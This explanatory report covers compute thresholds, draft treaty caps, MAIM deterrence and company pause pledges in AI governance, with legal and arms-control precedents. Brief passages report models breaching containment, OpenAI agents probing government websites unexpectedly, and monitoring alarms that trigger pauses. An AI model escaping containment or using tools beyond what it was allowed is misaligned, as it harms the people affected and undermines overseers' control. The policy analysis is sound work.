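By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced designating any model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. Neither *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) nor the Commission's report on the scientific panel's November meeting mentions such a designation. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, so a designation would probably become public.

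It is too early to conclude that the Commission is reluctant. Its power to fine providers began only on 2 August 2026, and it had appointed the panel in June. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials have also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. The Commission has evidently started with the largest developers. There may also be no model below the threshold that deserves designation.

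One proposed candidate is ESM3, a family of protein-design models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that such models could make several steps in developing a biological weapon easier, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about the danger. They put the training compute of the smallest version, which anyone can download, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is almost certainly for the largest version. By the Commission's formula, training the smallest version on one pass through the reported 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

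Either way, the main obstacle to designating ESM3 is what it generates, not how much compute was used to train it. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its guidelines normally require such a model to generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, even though the designation criteria expressly mention biological sequences. The guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions for unusually versatile models, so the Commission could try to include ESM3, but the developer would have a strong argument in court.

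Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest ESM3 model exceeded it about tenfold. Under this rule, officials did not have to decide whether the model was general-purpose.

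## Numerical caps and open-ended red lines in proposals for AI

The European and American thresholds apply to companies under one government's law. No agreement between states yet both limits AI development and specifies the consequences of a breach. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in late 2026 but published no such agreement. For now, the evidence on such limits comes from proposals and from companies' pledges about their own conduct.

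### A draft treaty with low caps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 naval treaty and the 1974 test ban as precedents for numerical caps, which they say prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a provision, not that it will work.

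| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model (post-training) | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any permitted training run | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Owners must register and house them in a monitored site |

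The main cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. At the chip prices used earlier for the EU threshold, a training run of that size would cost only about $1.1 million. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Many of these are freely available, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop developers from making them much more capable.

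Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose to limit compute instead, which is easier to define and measure. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they thought a cap set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. So they chose a level they considered safe with the algorithms of 2025, and wanted it to include some margin for algorithms to improve.

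That room would not last long if the cap stayed fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after *t* years would match one that needed 10²⁴ × 3*ᵗ* FLOP at the start. After about 2.1 years, a developer could lawfully build the equivalent of a 10²⁵ FLOP model. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two.

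The draft therefore also restricts research. It covers work on training methods that would "significantly increase" a general-purpose model's capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. Staying just under the cap is safe only if the research ban holds, so the exact cap depends on a discretionary standard.

A list of approved techniques gives firmer protection. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, so a developer cannot argue that a new method is too minor to matter. This is close to the all-or-none line that Schelling favoured. Officials could still loosen the restriction in small steps by adding one modest improvement after another to the list, though either the United States or China could veto an addition.

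The draft also forbids countries from splitting up groups of chips to avoid registering them. MIRI later widened its definition of a chip cluster because small groups of chips fell under the limit, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

The draft may leave a gap for repeated training, because its caps apply to a "training run" and its definitions do not specify whether to add up several runs on the same model. Two post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each comply, although together they would exceed the cap by 80 per cent. The EU's cumulative rule would add them if the same company carried out both. Under the draft, an inspector could refuse to approve the second run, but the definitions would not require a refusal.

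### Who could declare a breach of the draft treaty

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. A country that suspected another of a violation would first ask it for an explanation. The suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Council could take up the case. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

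The Council would decide by consensus, so it probably could not find the United States or China in breach unless the accused government agreed. Either country could also block a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at another country's request. Under snapback, by contrast, France or the United Kingdom acting alone could restore the sanctions on Iran.

The draft also lets any party take Protective Actions without a finding by the Council, on "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be "necessary and proportionate", and except in emergencies a government must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The United States or China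 could presumably block an unfavourable review of its own action.

One clause makes small breaches harder to excuse by requiring the parties to assume that any unauthorised AI development that breaches the training limits aims at superintelligence. A country that secretly trained a model with 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP could not defend itself by saying the model was harmless. But that assumption would not make an airstrike a proportionate response to a 5 per cent excess. The cap would determine whether a breach had occurred, and each government would still have to judge what response it justified. The treaty would have an unwritten threshold for response well above the written cap, as the Iran deal did.

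The draft would let the head of its technical body tighten a cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and a member that benefited from the old cap could refuse to approve it.

### Threatening sabotage without an exact line

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on deterrence and needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, starts from the view that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain overwhelming superiority through it.

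The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unconnected with AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes MAIM, under which a state would act before a rival's project succeeded, from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack.

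The threat applies to "destabilizing" AI projects, a term the original paper did not define precisely. One red line Hendrycks has given as an example is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI would design the next.

David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, set out the main objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argued that a workable red line must be one that a rival has to cross to get what it wants, and that the other side can monitor and communicate clearly. Automated research fails this test because each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last, so a state could advance by what he calls "salami slicing" without any step clearly crossing the line.

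A model built for programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a state need not run a separate project that others could identify. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can improve the model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to follow all this through espionage. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis replied that this was circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

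A simple calculation shows how far gradual progress supports the objection. If AI does a share *s* of a laboratory's research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the laboratory works 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would without AI.

| Share of work done by AI | Research speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In practice the increase would be smaller, because experiments also need time on chips. But even if AI's share of the work grew steadily, most of the acceleration would come near the end. This partly answers Abecassis, since a rise from 90 to 99 per cent would have large effects that outsiders might see. However, the clearest evidence would appear late, leaving little time to act on it.

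Threshold-hugging is also possible with a red line that looks all-or-none. If the line is research with no human involvement, as in the example, a laboratory could keep a few people to approve each experiment and say that it has not reached the line.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had full access to the model, whereas a foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgment with far less information.

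### Whether an ambiguous threat can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these criticisms in September 2025, maintaining that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would be a clear enough line. They said most projections put the time from that point to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thought the transition might happen too fast for a rival to notice and react. Neither side could point to a precedent, and the line's usefulness depends heavily on which side is right.

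Their broader reply was that deterrence does not need an exact line announced in advance. They cited cyberattacks as an example. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a rival may have had little reason to do so in peacetime. A national blackout would also be a single event that everyone noticed, while salami tactics consist of much smaller acts. The example therefore supports using ambiguity to deter one dramatic act, but it is little evidence that ambiguity would deter a series of minor ones.

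Hendrycks and Khoja also pointed out that the law constrains people with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". But courts interpret and apply those words. A court can order the parties to produce evidence and issue a ruling that binds both of them, and people can learn roughly what "reasonable" means from its earlier decisions. States threatening to sabotage each other would have no such court. They would be closer to the United States and the Soviet Union under SALT II, when each government judged for itself whether the other's encoding "impedes" verification and the two never agreed.

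They used tax law as their example of the opposite approach, describing it as particularly fragile and as one of the few areas of law that avoids loose standards. Their point about exact rules fits the chip controls, under which Nvidia designed products to the published figures. But tax law is less exact than they suggest. American businesses may deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", and courts can disregard a transaction whose only real purpose is to save tax. Congress wrote that second rule into statute in 2010, after courts had applied it for decades. Tax law is therefore better evidence for adding a loose standard to exact rules than for replacing the rules with one.

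The two writers conceded that threatening sabotage over something as ill-defined as "AGI", or human-level AI, would not shape a rival's expectations. They wanted governments to keep talking about which developments would bring which response. If talks failed, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

This use of mild sabotage is MAIM's best answer to small steps. The E3 had only one UN penalty to use against Iran and held it back for years. A government with a range of responses, from mild to severe, can answer a small step with one mild enough to be worth using. It also learns from the rival's reaction. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that refuses to negotiate and fortifies its data centres has confirmed its hostile intentions. In the earlier model of a defender facing repeated small steps, this would raise *p*, the probability that more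 will follow.

Mild sabotage may not achieve much, however. Abecassis described exercises in which players representing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects, but he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development altogether. He acknowledged that his sample was small. If both sides get used to a certain level of sabotage, it no longer signals that anyone has crossed a line.

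Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this danger comes with any race for superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because an ambiguous line leaves a government with no agreed figure against which to check its suspicions. American seismologists eventually corrected their estimates of Soviet tests because both governments had accepted a limit of 150 kilotons and could calibrate the measurements. Governments would have no equivalent way to show that an AI project had not been "destabilizing".

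### Company pledges that depend on rivals

Companies have faced a similar choice about when to hold back. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. Their proposals relied on companies acting together and partly on regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

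Anthropic's original written policy was to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called this a "binary trigger", and it did not mention rivals. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic's main reason was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone.

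Anthropic's old promise was looser than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This resembled the escalator clause in the London Naval Treaty, except that Anthropic did not have to notify or consult anyone.

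Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy says the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Instead, the company makes "competitor-contingent commitments", which aim to keep it in line with the recommendations when it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

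Each party to an arms control treaty is normally bound until another's breach releases it. Under its policy, Anthropic takes on the extra restraint only once it is confident about its rivals, and the wording leaves Anthropic to judge whether it is. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States needed some ground for concluding that Japan had exceeded the battleship limits before they could exceed them too. A company with a pledge like Anthropic's can decline the extra restraint merely because it has doubts about its rivals.

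That gives rivals little to gain from salami tactics against the pledge, since a small deviation could lead Anthropic to end its restraint without anyone having to prove a breach. But it also makes the restraint hard to start. If there are five relevant competitors and Anthropic is 90 per cent sure that each is complying, it can be only 59 per cent sure that all five are, assuming the doubts are independent.

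Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes the related criticism that conditional pauses require a company to act, or promise to act, on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence", which he says companies seldom do. He prefers a plan in which one company pauses first, on its own definition of a pause, and resumes if the others do not follow. Rivals could then respond to an actual pause. The company would still have to decide how closely they must follow, and a rival might slow down just enough to keep it paused.

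Anthropic's policy also tries to put a number on gradual progress towards automated research. The company will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to double, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if three times as much compute and three times better algorithms normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

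This threshold is much more definite than "destabilizing", and it partly answers Abecassis's objection by marking a point on a smooth curve. But the point is arbitrary. At 1.9 times the normal pace, the gain would be about 65-fold, and Anthropic could say it had not reached the threshold. Anthropic must also estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. And Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached the threshold, although the policy provides for outside review of its risk reports.

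### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 did not depend on competitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" in OpenAI's safety framework.

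The pause also covered only part of OpenAI's training. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended, before starting that run. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and would decide when it had enough evidence to resume.

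The company acted on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold, without waiting to establish that it had. It also adopted a default for some future alarms. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. As with snapback, the response goes ahead unless someone succeeds in stopping it, so delay and uncertainty no longer favour inaction.

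OpenAI later paused training again after its AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In both cases the company was responding to its own systems, so it could read the logs and stop the activity without anyone else's consent. A company watching a rival can do neither, so these pauses are weak evidence that a pledge triggered by a competitor's conduct would work.

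### A rival that advances in five steps

Suppose a rival power takes the five steps below over about a year. The fourth column adjusts each model's training compute to account for better methods, and the last column applies the earlier formula for research speed.

| Step | What the rival does | Training compute | Adjusted for better methods | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trains a model just under 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.95 × 10²⁴ | 0.95 × 10²⁴ | 2 times |
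| 2 | Trains a second model, overruns the planned total and blames a bad estimate | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2 times |
| 3 | Raises AI's share of its research from 50 to 70 per cent and finds a method that needs 20 per cent less compute | No new run | No new run | 3.3 times |
| 4 | Trains a third model with the new method | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 times |
| 5 | Raises AI's share to 90 per cent, with staff still approving every experiment | No new run | No new run | 10 times |

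No single step looks dramatic, but by the end the rival has a model equivalent to one 50 per cent above the cap, and its research goes five times as fast as it did at the start.

**Under the draft treaty**, assume that the rival is one of the two Council members. Step 1 is lawful, and the other side's inspectors have approved it. Step 2 is a 10 per cent breach. The inspectors can establish the figure, but the rival can call the breach an accident and block a Council finding. Step 3 is arguable, because a 20 per cent saving may not be "dramatic" enough to count as restricted research.

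Step 4 is much harder to excuse. The run is above the cap and uses a method that is not on the approved list, so the other side's inspectors can refuse permission before it begins. If the rival goes ahead anyway, it cannot claim an accident, and the other side may assume that the rival is seeking superintelligence. The other side can impose sanctions at once, though it must still judge whether anything stronger would be proportionate. The approval requirement matters more than the cap here because it forces the rival to stop or openly defy the inspectors.

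The treaty is weaker at step 5. It restricts what the rival may research but sets no limit on how much of the work AI may do. Scher and colleagues focused on training because it was not obvious in August 2025 that simply running the models of the time could do much to advance superintelligence. Six months later, Anthropic had difficulty ruling out automated research, which suggests that this assumption may not hold for long.

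**Under MAIM alone**, none of the steps crosses the line into research with no human involvement, so a government that waited for that would not act at all. It could respond earlier with mild sabotage, but without inspectors it might not know about steps 3 and 5, which take place inside a laboratory.

If the defender does find out, it could respond with quiet sabotage. In the earlier example, each step did the defender 3 units of harm and a full response did it 10. If sabotage would do it only 2, sabotage is worth using against a single step when the chance of preventing that step is more than two-thirds. At even odds, sabotage would prevent 1.5 units of harm on average, less than the 2 it causes. The defender might still use it to learn how the rival reacts. But if the exercises Abecassis described are a good guide and sabotage mostly causes delay, the rival will probably still complete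 all five steps, but later than planned.

Suppose an American company has made a **conditional pledge** to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP while it is confident that the rival's developers do the same. Without inspectors, it would have to rely on outside estimates, and even Epoch AI's "confident" ones may be wrong by a factor of 3, so it could not tell step 2 from step 1. A rumour might therefore end the pledge after step 1, or the pledge might survive past step 4.

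If treaty inspectors gave the company an accurate figure, it could drop its promise after step 2 without having to show that the excess was deliberate. The rival would have gained only one small breach before the company stopped holding back. But the company would respond by training larger models itself, which would take nothing away from the rival. If the company preferred to keep its promise, it could decide that an excess of 10 per cent had not shaken its confidence, and it would have to decide again at step 4, when the excess was 20 per cent.

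## Whether discretionary standards handle small steps better

The main limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence is a number of operations, while MAIM leaves each government to judge which AI projects are "destabilizing". Legal scholars call a fixed limit a rule and a discretionary one a standard. They have studied the choice between them mostly in domestic law, where a court makes the final decision.

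### Who works out what the law requires

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between the two as a question of when the law's content is worked out and who does that work. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 must find out what speed is safe, but it does so once, before anyone drives, and drivers and police then need only a sign and a speedometer. If it instead tells people to drive at a reasonable speed, it skips that research, but every driver must guess what a court would accept, and a court must work out the answer after each accident.

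Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to follow and apply. A rule is usually worth the effort when the same situation comes up thousands of times. People can also easily find out what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it. Kaplow treated how detailed a law should be as a separate question. The American chip controls are complicated, but they are still a rule, because officials settled the formula before anyone sold a chip under it.

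Standards might suit arms control, where there are few parties and each dispute is unusual, if states had a common judge to settle what a standard means. They usually don't, which is also a weakness of MAIM. An international court can decide a case only if both governments have consented, and they seldom consent in cases about weapons. Each government must then judge breaches for itself, and declaring or acting on a breach could lead to a war or a trade dispute, a risk that a judge who finds a driver negligent does not face. A government may therefore decide whether a breach is "significant" by asking whether it wants to respond.

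Officials within one government may also disagree on a standard. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, describes how American policymakers argued throughout the Cold War over whether Soviet forces had reached a dangerous level. Doves thought the United States was safe as long as it could still destroy the Soviet Union after a surprise attack. Hawks saw the large Soviet force of land-based missiles as preparation for a first strike. Their underlying disagreement was about Soviet intentions, which counting missiles could not settle. They agreed only after the Soviet Union accepted inspections and cuts in treaties of 1987 and 1991, although the structure of its nuclear force had not changed much. Lebovic sees more merit in a line at nuclear testing, because nobody can mistake an explosion for something else. But a test comes late, since a state needs the material for a bomb before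 it can test one.

### When a measure stops tracking the danger

Numerical limits usually restrict something easy to measure that stands in for the real concern. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when such a proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. On the accepted reading, the missile was never in orbit and was therefore lawful, even though it could evade the American early-warning system. SALT II banned such missiles in 1979.

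Soviet engineers had started on this design in the early 1960s, so the treaty did not prompt it, but the treaty's wording left room for the weapon. A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit its gaps. A 1992 American law imposed royalties on equipment that made digital copies of music, but its definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When MP3 players arrived, a court found that the law did not cover them, and acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

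Training compute has the same weakness, since a developer can improve a model by methods that are largely left out of the count. A standard stays useful for longer because whoever applies it can assess the danger at the time. The Institute recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating their purpose in the text. A legislature can do all three. The parties to a treaty can also state a purpose, but they can revise the number only if the state that benefits from the gap agrees.

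### How large the penalty must be

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) describes two opposite effects of uncertainty about a limit. Someone who goes too far may escape punishment, which weakens deterrence. But each step back from the limit lowers the chance of punishment, which gives people a reason to do less than the law allows. The size of the penalty largely determines which effect is stronger.

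Suppose each unit of some activity is worth 1 to a state, up to 140 units. Under a rule, other states penalise anything above 100. Under a vague standard, the state does not know where they will draw the line, and the chance of a penalty rises evenly from zero at 60 units to certainty at 140.

With a penalty of 100, the rule stops the state at 100 units, because going to 140 would leave it with only 40 after the penalty. Under the standard, each unit above 60 adds a one-in-eighty chance of losing 100. Each of those units therefore gains the state 1 but adds an expected loss of 1.25, so the state stops at 60.

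With a penalty of 50, the rule still works, since 100 is better than 140 − 50 = 90. But under the standard, each extra unit adds only 0.625 to the expected penalty, so the state goes to 140 and accepts the penalty.

The vague standard restrains this state only if the penalty is above 80, while the rule needs a penalty above 40. Calfee and Craswell's formula for the best fixed fine divides the harm from one more unit by the extra chance of punishment that unit brings. If that harm is also 1, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1/80), or 80. The next table adds a standard with a narrower grey area and shows how much activity the state chooses.

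| Where the line may lie | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 70 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Between 80 and 120 | 140 | 140 | 80 | 80 |
| Between 60 and 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 60 |

In each row, the penalty has to exceed what the state would give up by staying at the highest level that is certain to be safe, which is 40 units for the rule, 60 for the narrower standard and 80 for the wider one. Penalties between states are often weak or slow, which favours the rule. When the penalty is strong, a vague standard ends threshold-hugging at 100, but it makes the state give up as many as 40 units of activity that might have drawn no objection.

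So far the state has chosen its level only once, but salami tactics let it learn as it goes. Suppose the other states have a definite line in mind somewhere between 60 and 140, and will impose a single penalty of 100 when the state crosses it. The state moves up 10 units at a time, and whenever a step brings no response, it learns that the line is higher. It now gains by continuing as far as 90. It has a three-in-eight chance of crossing the line on the way, and if it does, it faces no further penalty and continues to 140.

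On average this earns the state about 71, compared with 60 if it had stayed put. Its activity averages about 109 units, more than the 100 the rule would have allowed, so small steps have undone the restraint that the vague standard seemed to provide. This result depends on there being a single, all-or-nothing penalty. If the other states could impose a further penalty of 100 for each additional step, the state would do best to stay at 60.

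Enforcers also tend to pursue the worst violations first. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov find that uncertainty is costly to firms under this kind of enforcement, because a firm that turns out to have broken the law is more likely to have broken it badly. They cite a survey in which three-quarters of 2,580 businesses across 35 jurisdictions said they would pay higher taxes for clearer rules on tax planning. But in their model, a firm that dislikes uncertainty may comply slightly more or slightly less. An enforcer who concentrates on the worst violations also leaves the small ones alone, which helps a state using salami tactics.

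### The American warning to Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama told a reporter that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" there would cross a red line and change his calculus, according to the transcript from the White House (2012). He did not say how many weapons he meant or how he would respond. Moments later he repeated the warning without mentioning quantity, saying that movement or use of the weapons would have "enormous consequences". The Syrian government could have understood the line as covering any use or only large-scale use.

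Reports of small attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, followed over the winter and spring. In April 2013 the administration told senators that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used chemical weapons on a small scale. It wanted firmer evidence before acting. In June it said it was now highly confident and estimated that several attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. It promised more support to the opposition but did not attack the government's forces.

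On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after the warning, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The United States estimated that 1,429 people died. Other estimates were lower, but still several hundred. Obama decided on air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them, where many members opposed them. Instead, Russia and the United States agreed in September on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

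Up to Ghouta, events look like small steps against a vague limit. Each unanswered attack suggested that the real American threshold was higher. But Syria's government denied the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was testing Obama or fighting the war with the weapons it had. Ghouta is hard to explain as an attempt to stay below "a whole bunch". The government may have misjudged the line, like the probing state in the example that takes one step too many, or its officers may have fired more than it intended.

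It is also unclear whether a more precise warning would have worked better. A red line at any use of chemical weapons would have helped only if Obama had been ready to bomb Syria over an attack that killed a few people. His reluctance to enter the war may explain both the vague wording and the weak response to the early attacks. Still, the threat had some effect, since Syria gave up most of its stockpile when strikes seemed close, something it had shown no sign of doing before.

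From April 2014 the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on opposition-held towns. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Chlorine is on none of them, because industry and waterworks use it in enormous quantities. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, because the convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose.

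The schedules gave Syria no legal excuse, but they helped it in practice because it had to surrender the ingredients for sarin and could keep its chlorine. Most chlorine attacks also killed few people. In 2015 Obama observed that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, though he accepted that this use of it could be prohibited. His administration never used force over it. President Trump did, together with Britain and France, in April 2018 after an attack on Douma. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, later attributed that attack to Syria and found that chlorine had killed 43 people. The same law had applied to the earlier attacks, but the death toll and the president were different.

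### What research on ambiguous threats has found

Leaders may prefer vague threats because they can back down from them with less political damage. Researchers tested this on 1,001 American adults, who read about a fictional president facing a chemical attack by North Korea. Some read that he had threatened an "overwhelming" response with all military options open, others that he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, and a control group read no threat. North Korea then attacked. When the president responded without nuclear weapons, his approval was no lower after the vague threat than after no threat, but it was a good deal lower after the explicit one. People did recognize the nuclear hint in the vague threat, since a second group of 151 thought a nuclear response about equally likely after either threat.

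A threat that leaders can abandon with little political harm should also be less convincing, which would count against ambiguity if leaders fear being caught in a bluff. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that simply failing to carry out a threat does them only minor political harm, and that they avoid reckless bluffs mostly because such bluffs make for bad policy. If so, making a threat explicit adds less to its credibility. Neither argument establishes what a foreign government believes, and the survey measured only how Americans judged an imaginary president.

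Cebul and his co-authors argue that a threat works only if the other side also expects to be left alone when it complies, which they say helps explain why the United States has such a poor record of coercing weaker countries. A vague standard makes it harder to assure a state that it will be left alone. In the example with the wide grey area, a state that stops at 100 units still has a 50 per cent chance of a penalty, so it has little reason to accept such a limit in a treaty, whatever it might do under threat.

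Letting a small step pass does not always invite a larger one. *When to Appease and When to Punish* models a small attack that may precede a bigger one and finds more than one possible outcome. In one of them, restraint is not a sign of weakness, contrary to the usual belief. This supports leaving a government some room to ignore a minor breach, but it does not help the government tell which situation it is in, and a state using salami tactics will try to hide that.

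### "Material breach" in treaty law

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out when one party's breach can release the others. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one lets the other suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a treaty with more than two parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters wrote this last clause largely with disarmament treaties in mind.

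Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty or violates an "essential" provision. "Essential" describes the provision, not the size of the violation. On a literal reading, exceeding the central limit of an arms treaty by 1 per cent would be a material breach, while ignoring a minor reporting duty for years might not be. This reading would remove much of the advantage of small steps. Governments rarely press it, because lawyers dispute whether a trivial violation can count, and a state that ended a treaty over 1 per cent would appear to have wanted an excuse. The article also allows a party to respond more modestly by suspending only part of the treaty.

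The procedure gives the accused state time. Under the convention, a government must give notice of what it intends to do, normally at least three months ahead. If the other side objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement. After a year without one, either can ask for conciliation, but the conciliators' report does not bind them.

The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how long a government may take to declare a material breach. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, but it did not declare a material breach until December 2018. It suspended its obligations the following February and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just below the banned range, while the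 United States said Russia had flown it much farther. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and no independent body could settle the dispute.

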